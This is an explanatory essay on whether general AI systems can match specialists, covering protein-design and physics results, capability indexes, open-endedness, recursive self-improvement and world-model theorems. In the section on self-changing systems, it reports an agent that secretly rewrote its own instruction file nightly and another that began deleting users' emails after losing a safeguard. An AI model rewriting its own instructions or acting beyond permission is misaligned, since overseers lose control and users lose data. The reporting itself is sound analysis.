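In his 2017 essay, which he later republished on his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel wrote that any general intelligence would be "outcompeted by specialists". As an example, he cited research on programs that play computer games, in which no program did well across all the games. In a later note, he accepts that single agents can now do very well across multiple tasks and expects to see AI of human-level generality in his lifetime, but he still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

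Specialised systems still excel in some fields. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, for example, predicted storm paths very accurately in the 2025 Atlantic season. But this record shows only how the model compares with other weather models and human forecasters, not whether a general model with the same weather data would do worse.

Protein design offers a more direct comparison. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. A partner company, Onava, made some of the proteins and tested whether they bound to their targets. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), says that 35 of them bound. A Chinese one, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), says that the models' experimental success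 rate was still lower than that of specialised models.

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that bind to a target (laboratory test) | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |
| Proteins built around a given structural feature (computer test) | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Proteins with a given overall fold (computer test) | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
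| Fitting small molecules to proteins (computer test) | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The specialist did better in the laboratory test, which is the most informative one. GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised models. It designed only the shapes of the small proteins, and the specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. However, RFdiffusion's 19% comes from an earlier experiment by its own developers, not a side-by-side trial. The choice of targets could also have changed the overall rate considerably, since 35 of the 322 designs bound, 18 of them to one target and only 1 to another.

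The general models look stronger in the computer tests, but those tests are less reliable. The 43.7% came from an unreleased OpenAI research model, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. oaoage adds that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4b micro, it warned that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because better scores may not lead to better real-world results.

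In another laboratory test, GPT-6 models redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound. This task starts from antibodies that already work, so the figure is not comparable with the 10.9%.

The models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's task, so AlphaFold still supports the case for specialists five years later. RFdiffusion is no longer the best specialist to compare with. In October, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced a new specialised model that surpasses its predecessors.

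This supports only part of Richards's forecast that proteins and conversation would need separate systems. By November 2026, general chat models could do some of the protein work about as well as a good specialised model from a few years earlier, but they could not yet do the rest. The two kinds of system are also getting harder to tell apart. *AMix-2* (2026) describes a model that treats protein sequences and ordinary language as parts of one vocabulary, so it can both answer questions about proteins and design them. The model replaces several narrower ones but is still specialised compared with GPT-6.

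### Physics and mathematics

The best evidence for general systems comes from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for unpublished research problems whose answers were easy to check and hard to guess, and collected 50 on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. They doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field much longer.

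Five ordinary commercial or open-weight AI agents then tried to solve the problems without hints. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two Chinese open-weight models solved 27 and 21. The top two each solved 46 without web access, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature. The experts found errors in their own solutions when they checked several GPT-6 Astra answers that had at first seemed wrong.

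Chandra and colleagues conclude that the agents have broader knowledge than any individual and calculate as well as world experts in each specialty. This contradicts the claim that a broad learner must be mediocre at everything. Each agent had only one run. Some contributors had also used AI to work on their problems, so information about the answers may have leaked to the developers. Neither limitation is likely to explain a score of 49 out of 50.

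The test covers only one part of a physicist's job, applying known techniques to new cases. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents have poor taste in choosing problems and are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. The results show that a general AI system can match human specialists, but not that it would beat a specialised physics system, because none was tested.

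General-purpose technology was also at least partly responsible for the mathematical results of 2026. Chandra and colleagues credit AI agents with solving several important open problems. One was the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, which OpenAI announced it had solved in September. Another was the "dying percolation conjecture", about when clusters in a random grid become infinitely large. Chandra and colleagues define an agent as a large language model with software that lets it use tools, so the core of each system was the same general type of model that writes emails and computer code. Some of the people instructing the agents had no formal training in mathematics.

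The systems may still have been specialised in some ways. The software around a language model can be specific to mathematics, and Chandra and colleagues mention that such tools have done well there. A company can also give a general model a lot of extra training on mathematics, which is unusually easy to train on because a computer can check formal proofs. The successes are therefore evidence against the idea that only a dedicated theorem prover could reach this level, but they don't show that equal progress will follow in subjects where answers are harder to check.

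### How uneven are general models?

General models do much worse at some everyday work. The research group Epoch AI tested them on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the main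 findings.

Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one employer, and they are unusual because Epoch does research about AI. Still, models from the same family could solve almost any well-defined physics calculation but could not reliably produce work that a research group would accept from its staff. The researcher Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" for this sort of reason (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

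If AI systems' scores on different tests share a common factor, "general ability" in AI may be more than a name for a collection of unrelated skills. Psychologists use the term for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Hoel pictured mental abilities as sliders, most of which move down when others move up. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to him, points out that human abilities mostly rise and fall together, with striking imbalances only in rare cases such as savants. If trade-offs between skills were a law of intelligence, people who were better at one skill would tend to be worse at others.

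AI models show a similar but imperfect pattern. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, which makes sense only if strong models tend to do well on most of them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the score down by subject.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
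| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra trails in software engineering, where it would lead if a single factor determined every score. The gap between its scores in the two subjects is three times its overall lead. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also have almost the same score on the index, although they were 17 points apart on Epoch's real work.

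So there is probably a common factor, but it leaves out differences that matter in practice. The factor may exist because skills transfer from one subject to another, or because companies add data and computing power for every subject whenever they train a new model. Scores would rise together in both cases, but only transfer would help a model with a subject that its developers had neglected. These indexes also compare general models only with each other. The common factor would look much weaker if they included hurricane forecasters and AlphaFold.

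### What sets the trade-off?

Whether a generalist or a specialist performs better depends partly on capacity. Suppose again that two domains each require a million bits of knowledge, 800,000 of which are the same. A model with room for 1.2 million bits can master both domains, while one with room for only a million must leave out something a specialist would keep. Two separate specialists, however, need 2 million bits in total. The generalist therefore does worse if it can be no bigger than one specialist, but better if it can use the combined capacity of two. The leading language models are far larger than AlphaFold, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the main reason they struggle with proteins.

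The overlap between subjects probably matters more there. The scientific literature explains how proteins bind and which shapes are stable, and a model that has learned this from text can apply it by writing code. Predicting a whole structure from a sequence depends more on regularities in large databases of known proteins, and physics papers and computer code contain little about those. If this explanation is right, general models would improve if they trained on such data, but their knowledge of other subjects would help little.

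Price matters even when a generalist could do the job well. Suppose a general agent costs $3 per job, while a specialist costs $1 million to build and then 10 cents per job. The specialist becomes cheaper only after about 345,000 jobs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recall Adam Smith's point that market size limits the division of labour, which applies here too. A large or valuable enough market, such as weather forecasting, can support a specialist, but a job that comes up twice a year usually can't unless specialists become very cheap to build, as they might if general agents learn to build them.

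When the best general model is too expensive for a task, the alternative is often a cheaper general model rather than a specialised one. Mowshowitz finds that for most purposes Claude Fable 5.2, at $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5. Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks don't justify Fable 5.2's price.

Widespread use of specialists would not show that generalists are worse at the work. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which says that a less able producer can still be useful to a more able one. Suppose a general agent could earn $100 an hour writing software or $20 an hour sorting documents, while a specialist can only sort documents and earns $10 an hour. The agent should write software and leave the documents to the specialist, although it is better at both.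 This holds only while computing power is scarce enough that the agent can't run another copy of itself.

Specialised systems are least likely to compete for work that is rare, varied or hard to define in advance. Much of Epoch's work is of this kind, and general models still compete mainly with people for it.

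## Can a learner widen its own range of competence?

A system that can't do a job today may learn to do it later, so comparing finished systems misses part of what a general learner could become. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this idea precise in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. They argue that any AI that surpasses all humans at a wide range of tasks must be open-ended, because this is how human societies build up knowledge and technology.

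### What counts as open-ended?

The definition involves a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or game strategies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

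E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

An observer who stopped learning at time t would therefore always meet something harder to predict further on. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that seeing more of the past always makes a given artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system meets both conditions.

A television that shows random static is not open-ended, because it fails the novelty condition. The observer soon learns that every shade is equally likely at every point on the screen, and after that nothing gets harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to new channels, each with its own arbitrary pattern of noise, every switch brings something new. But watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the learnability condition fails.

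The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them, but an engineering student would find them novel and learnable. Open-endedness also depends on the observer's memory. A person who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles will eventually start forgetting the early ones, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder to follow. So a system can stop being open-ended for humans because they can no longer understand it, even while its abilities keep growing.

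This definition of open-endedness is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Suppose a drunkard takes a one-metre step to the left or right at random every second, and an observer predicts that he will be wherever he was last seen. If he was last seen at second t, the expected squared error of the prediction for second T is T − t, which grows as the observer looks further ahead and shrinks with each new sighting. The walk is therefore open-ended for this observer, although the drunkard isn't getting better at anything. Hughes and colleagues let the observer's choice of error measure determine what counts as interesting, so evidence that a system is open-ended is not by itself evidence that its competence is growing.

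### What limited AlphaGo and AdA?

The paper uses AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, as its example of a system that is open-ended in one domain. Its artifacts are the strategies it produced during training. These included moves that professional players would almost never make, but that AlphaGo used to beat the best of them. People who studied its play won more often against it, yet further training produced strategies that beat them again. The game kept the search manageable but also limited what AlphaGo could learn. The rules of Go contain no information about chemistry or finance, and playing more games would not have added any.

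AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, had a much wider range of tasks. It learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants, which combined different landscapes with different games. Training favoured the tasks it could currently learn most from. AdA gradually learned to solve unfamiliar tasks with little or no practice, but the novelty levelled off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of AdA's neural network, since AdA generalised more widely when its developers increased either the number of tasks or the size of the network.

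A single program generates all 25 billion variants, and about 35 bits are enough to specify any one of them, so they vary less than one might expect from their number. A learner that has mastered what they have in common has little left to learn, no matter how many it hasn't tried.

Hughes and colleagues did not count the language models of 2024 as open-ended, because those models learned from fixed collections of data and would eventually stop surprising an observer who could model the same data. The researchers expected that adding more such data would soon bring little further improvement, and they recommended combining language models with processes that propose and test new ideas. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 fit this recommendation fairly well, because a computer can check the proofs that a model proposes.

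### Which systems have changed themselves?

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) follow the recommendation directly. They point out that most systems that use language models to evolve solutions work towards a fixed objective, whereas living things must keep adapting to one another. They had a language model evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a computer's memory. The objective keeps changing as the opponents improve, as in AlphaGo's self-play, and the rules of a game again set the boundary.

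*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) lists open-ended methods outside games, in programming, scientific discovery and robotics. According to the paper, fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, but some agents already modify themselves. One example is OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's computer. In one report the paper cites, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks. Users can also install "Self-Evolve" add-ons, which let an agent rewrite its settings, prompts and memory without asking.

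An agent that rewrites its instructions has not necessarily become more capable. When another OpenClaw agent condensed its memory to save space, it lost the instruction to ask before deleting a user's emails, so it began deleting them. These incidents are good evidence that self-modification makes agents harder to control, but no evidence that it makes them competent in new domains.

### Does self-play escape the no-free-lunch theorems?

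A learner that rewrites its own code is still a single procedure for turning data into predictions, because its original code includes the rules by which it rewrites itself. The no-free-lunch theorems for prediction and Putnam's construction therefore apply to the whole process.

Self-play is a partial exception to the theorem about search. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready consider a learner that plays practice games to train a champion, which then faces an opponent in a real match. They prove that some training methods perform better than others even when performance is averaged over all possible games.

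A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the champion has two moves, A and B, the opponent has two replies to each, and each of the four combinations is either a win or a loss for the champion. There are then 2^4 = 16 possible games. The learner may test two combinations before it chooses a move, and in the match the opponent will find the best reply.

| Method | Rule for choosing a move | Games won out of 16 |
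|---|---|---|
| Test both replies to A | Play A if it won both times, otherwise B | 7 |
| Test one reply to A and one to B | Play a move that won its test | 6 |

Only 7 of the 16 games have a move that wins against both replies, so the method that concentrates on A could not do better. The other method sometimes picks a move that beat the reply the learner tested but loses to the one it didn't test.

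In ordinary search, an algorithm's score depends only on the points it has tried. The champion's score also depends on replies that the learner may never have tested, so a method that tests more informative combinations has an advantage. Wolpert and Macready also describe how a learner can save effort by no longer exploring a move once it has led to an outcome worse than another move's worst possible outcome.

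This free lunch is real but small. It comes from knowing how the opponent will choose, and it gives the learner no knowledge of the game itself. To guarantee that its champion avoids the worst possible result, a learner must test every reply to at least one move, which is infeasible in Go. AlphaGo's strength must owe much more to regularities in Go than to this theorem. Wolpert and Macready also find that the no-free-lunch result holds for the usual kind of biological coevolution, where species adapt to each other but nobody trains a champion for a later match.

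### Where can new bias come from?

AlphaGo Zero needed no records of human games because the rules of Go are a short and complete description of everything that can happen on the board. The program could generate as much experience as it had time to compute. Nobody has such a description of how customers, soldiers or immune systems behave, or at least not one that a computer could run quickly enough. In those domains, a learner has to get its bias from data, tests or an environment that can surprise it. (A broad predictor needs a lot of such knowledge, as Legg's theorem implies in extreme cases.)

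Better data seems to have contributed most to recent progress in language models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public model designs and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations per model and tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the ratio could differ for the largest models.

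Tests can add information that a learner's own guesses lack. If one guess in a million passes a test, finding it gives the learner about 20 bits of information, although this takes about a million attempts on average. But the learner acquires whatever bias the test rewards, which may not be the one its developers wanted. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined software changes by AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

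The choice of training environment similarly affects what a model becomes competent at. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from about when companies introduced reasoning models and began to use much more reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, the new training extended the models' competence mainly to the kinds of task it included.

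### Are ambitious goals best pursued indirectly?

In 2015 the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued that people reach ambitious objectives best by not pursuing them directly. The intermediate steps to a great discovery rarely resemble it, so someone who keeps only what looks like progress will discard them. In a maze, for instance, a robot may have to move away from the exit to get around a wall. A robot that accepts only moves towards the exit will get stuck at the wall, while one that looks for places it hasn't been will eventually get out.

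Among the systems that Hughes and colleagues discuss, POET gives the best evidence that a learner can widen its own range of competence. The program evolved simulated terrains together with agents that learned to cross them, and it sometimes moved agents from one terrain to another. Some agents eventually crossed difficult terrains where direct training had failed, using skills they had learned on other terrains. But POET too would level off once its agents could cross every terrain that its designers had made possible.

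Stanley and Lehman's argument seems to weaken the picture of a dangerous agent that pursues one goal relentlessly. If they are right, such an agent would be a poor inventor and might lose to a society whose members explore whatever interests them. The argument is strongest for goals that depend on discoveries nobody can foresee.

The argument is much weaker against an agent that can plan. The robot in the maze fails because it judges each step by its distance from the exit, whereas a robot with a map would move away from the exit when the route required it. Without a map, an agent that understood Stanley and Lehman's argument could still explore widely for the sake of its goal, much as a company that wants profits funds research with no obvious use. Money, computing power and knowledge are useful for so many goals that the agent could seek them without knowing its exact route. Many harmful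 plans, such as stealing money, also require no great discovery.

An open-ended system might also have no fixed goal. Sheth and colleagues think this creates a different problem, because people can't assume that last month's check of the system's behaviour still applies. They compare such systems to humans, whose evolution favoured reproduction but who pursue other things, such as sugar.

### Is building systems one skill or many?

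In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes argues that an agent need not fold proteins itself if it can build a system that does. He puts "building a system for" before each of the unrelated jobs Richards listed, and says it is then much less obvious that no AI could do them all. As evidence that such work has a common core, he suggests asking the founder of any successful company to list everything they had to figure out.

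Whether this reply works depends on how much building one system has in common with building the next. Some of the work carries over, because each project involves reading what others have tried, collecting data, choosing a method, and finding out why the first version failed. The search program of Teney and colleagues is a modest example, since it found suitable activation functions for many different data sets.

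But other parts of the skill don't carry over from one project to the next. Byrnes gave his imaginary von Neumann thirty years for every problem. If nearly all the skill carried over, the later problems should take him much less time. Someone who builds a materials factory has to learn which impurities matter, and experience with traffic won't help with that. Suppose the common part takes nine years to learn and each domain adds one. One builder then needs 19 years for ten domains, while ten builders who each start from nothing need 100 years in total. If the common part takes one year and each domain adds nine, the single builder needs 91 years, only nine fewer than the ten builders.

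Current models do not settle which case is closer to the truth, but they show that this skill can lag behind others. The agents that did well at physics calculations were poor at choosing problems, and Epoch AI's study of real work found similar weaknesses. Byrnes imagined an agent that knows how to approach a problem and lacks only the specialist's technique, whereas the models of late 2026 are closer to having the technique without knowing how to approach the problem.

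### Could an AI that is good at AI research open up other domains?

AI research differs from other domains because its products are learners. A system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could still build systems for other domains or a broader version of itself, so competence in this one field could lead to generality. AI research is also well suited to automation, since much of the work takes place on computers and many experiments produce a score.

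Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI systems help create more capable successors. The term includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon die out. Under a definition this broad, few people dispute that a feedback loop exists, but they disagree about how strong it is.

Chollet has long argued that it is weak. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that scientific progress is linear even though each result helps to produce the next and the number of scientists grows exponentially. He expected the intelligence of a self-improving AI to stagnate soon. In his 2017 essay, he added that no single human can design an AI greater than themselves. Civilisation as a whole does that, with its books, computers and accumulated mathematics, and future AIs would contribute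 to this process just as humans do. When one part of the process improves, other parts become bottlenecks.

Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, argues that civilisation's head start can give it very little advantage. Humans built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days. He asks what makes designing AI different from playing Go in this respect. He also argues that human minds don't combine efficiently, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. He disputes the claim that self-improving processes are linear in practice by citing the exponential growth of the world economy.

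His question about Go has a good answer. AlphaGo Zero could play any number of practice games at little cost, while an AI researcher may need months on an expensive computing cluster to find out whether a new design works at full scale. Growth in the world economy also came partly from population growth. But Chollet's argument depends on how narrow the bottlenecks are, not just on their existence.

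Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had no faster computers for their experiments, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. That is roughly what would happen if 2% of the time in a project went to experiments that nobody could speed up:

1 / (0.02 + 0.98/1000) ≈ 48

If the experiments took 20% of the time, the factor would be only 5. But fast thinkers could redesign their work to rely less on slow experiments, so even a 20% share would not set a permanent limit.

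In a blog post about Chollet's essay, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains an individual's influence. But he thought science had been accelerating because scientists use their discoveries to make further ones, and he expected this to continue through better tools. He did not think it was helpful to describe AI as a new species.

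The returns to intelligence could also diminish as it grows. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, considers a system whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence at time T then grows like T log T, so it would rise about 15-fold between steps 100 and 1,000, only slightly more than the 10-fold rise under linear growth. If the rate were proportional to intelligence itself, growth would be exponential, and if it were proportional to the square, intelligence would in theory become infinite in a finite time. The post describes diminishing returns as plausible because chess programs show them, but it leaves open whether AI design is similar, and no theorem about learning establishes which of these equations is right.

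### The evidence of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. The measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is the log loss from the coin-flip comparison, averaged over many pieces of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training models to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data, so this measure is the key to tracking progress. Most of the figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last comes from a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

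| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 48% over this period.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Falling from 0.732 to 0.70 would take two and a half months at the new rate and almost a year and a half at the old one. He also thinks AI could bring an avalanche of fundamental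 advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

The data do not show what caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI was mostly catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. gw does not claim to know this, but treats it as the default explanation unless a better one emerges. AI could still have provided some help under this explanation. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent contributed insights about pretraining, and that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's agents could complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

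Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o3, two earlier OpenAI models, had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on an index of capabilities as 127 and 149. The loss figures are also weak evidence about how well the models predict anything other than code, because OpenAI measured them on text from its own codebase.

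More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR extensive access to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. 虎嗅网 reports METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing at 1.9 times the historical rate, with other explanations still possible. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might soon reach this threshold. In the personal essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic already has.

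The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI research agents caused Anthropic's progress to double in speed in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running forum thread, he observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its agents were too weak to have been responsible. That change coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, and Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

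A single doubling in the speed of progress has very different consequences from repeated doublings. Suppose the first advance takes a year and each advance makes the next twice as fast. The second then takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of them fit within two years. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds in some way like this, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But nostalgebraist finds that progress at each company was roughly linear both before and after its jump. The two straight lines that Cotra and Denain fitted can't show whether the speed keeps doubling, because a straight line assumes a constant speed after the break.

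There is better evidence that AI helps individual researchers. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. The speedup to the company's research as a whole depends on whether it also has enough computing power for the extra experiments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder for tests to measure.

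Even if AI research sped up greatly, that would not make every other domain easy. Better learning methods would reduce the data a new domain requires, and an AI could help design the experiments that produce that data. But a drug trial would still take as long as the disease takes to respond, so competence would probably spread first to fields where a computer can check the results.

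## Does broad competence make a system goal-directed?

A system could surpass every human at chemistry, law and software and still do nothing except answer questions. Three claims about a broadly competent system are easy to confuse: that it can pursue goals people give it, that it contains a model of the world, and that it has goals of its own, which it would pursue even if nobody asked it to. Recent theorems prove that an agent able to pursue many assigned goals must contain a model of its environment, but they don't address whether it has goals of its own.

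### How do an agent's choices reveal a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The goal comes from outside, like an instruction to a robot. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, and harder ones combine several of these in sequence. "Clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has three steps, so its depth is 3.

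Two numbers describe how capable an agent is. The maximum depth n is the length of the longest goals it can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot finishes a job 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 finishes it at least 72% of the time.

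The environment consists of states and fixed probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. In this paper, a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities with bounded error. Richens and colleagues show how to extract one without looking inside the agent, by offering it pairs of goals and watching its first move.

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. It is told to either press a blue button and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then open it more than k times. The robot makes the same ten pushes either way, so its choice of button is a bet on how many will succeed. When k is 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance, and the best possible agent presses red. When k is 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, and it presses blue. From the switch at seven out of ten, an observer can infer that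 the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

A less capable agent gives a less precise answer. With δ = 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely outcome if that outcome is at least half as likely as the other, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. It can't come at 5, because "at most five" has only a 15% chance.

Repeating this for every transition gives a complete model. For any n greater than 1, the error of each estimate P̂ satisfies

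|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51 (25 tries at the transition), and at most about 0.033 at depth 501 (250 tries). Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible one at depth 45,001 would still reveal P to within about 0.033.

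The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound at depth 501 is about 0.002, twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the definition while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

### What does the theorem leave out?

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. A gambler who had memorised the right answer to every bet would reveal the odds in the same way. The theorem therefore establishes a world model only in the sense of knowledge implicit in a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term is still ambiguous and can cover anything from a video generator to this implicit knowledge.

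Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 50, the extracted model's average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the method still worked. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from those steps. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model acquire one.

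The proof also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees everything and doesn't randomise. It further assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which rules out permanent mistakes.

An agent that cares only about the next step does not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals no bound on any transition probability. If it presses the left switch to light a lamp, the left switch must be at least as good as the right one, but it might work 90% of the time or 1% of the time. (Such an agent may still contain a world model, but its competence doesn't prove it.)

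The theorem also limits AI agents with longer goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. Where nobody can learn such a model, because data are scarce or the system is too unpredictable, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. This limit applies in ordinary environments, but it also applies to humans, who accomplish a great deal with inaccurate models.

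### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (February 2026), Cifuentes removed two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose at random between actions, provided δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that picked a button by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of winning each bet, while revealing nothing about the door. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than for agents that don't randomise. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 250 tries, the error is at most about 0.046 instead of 0.033.

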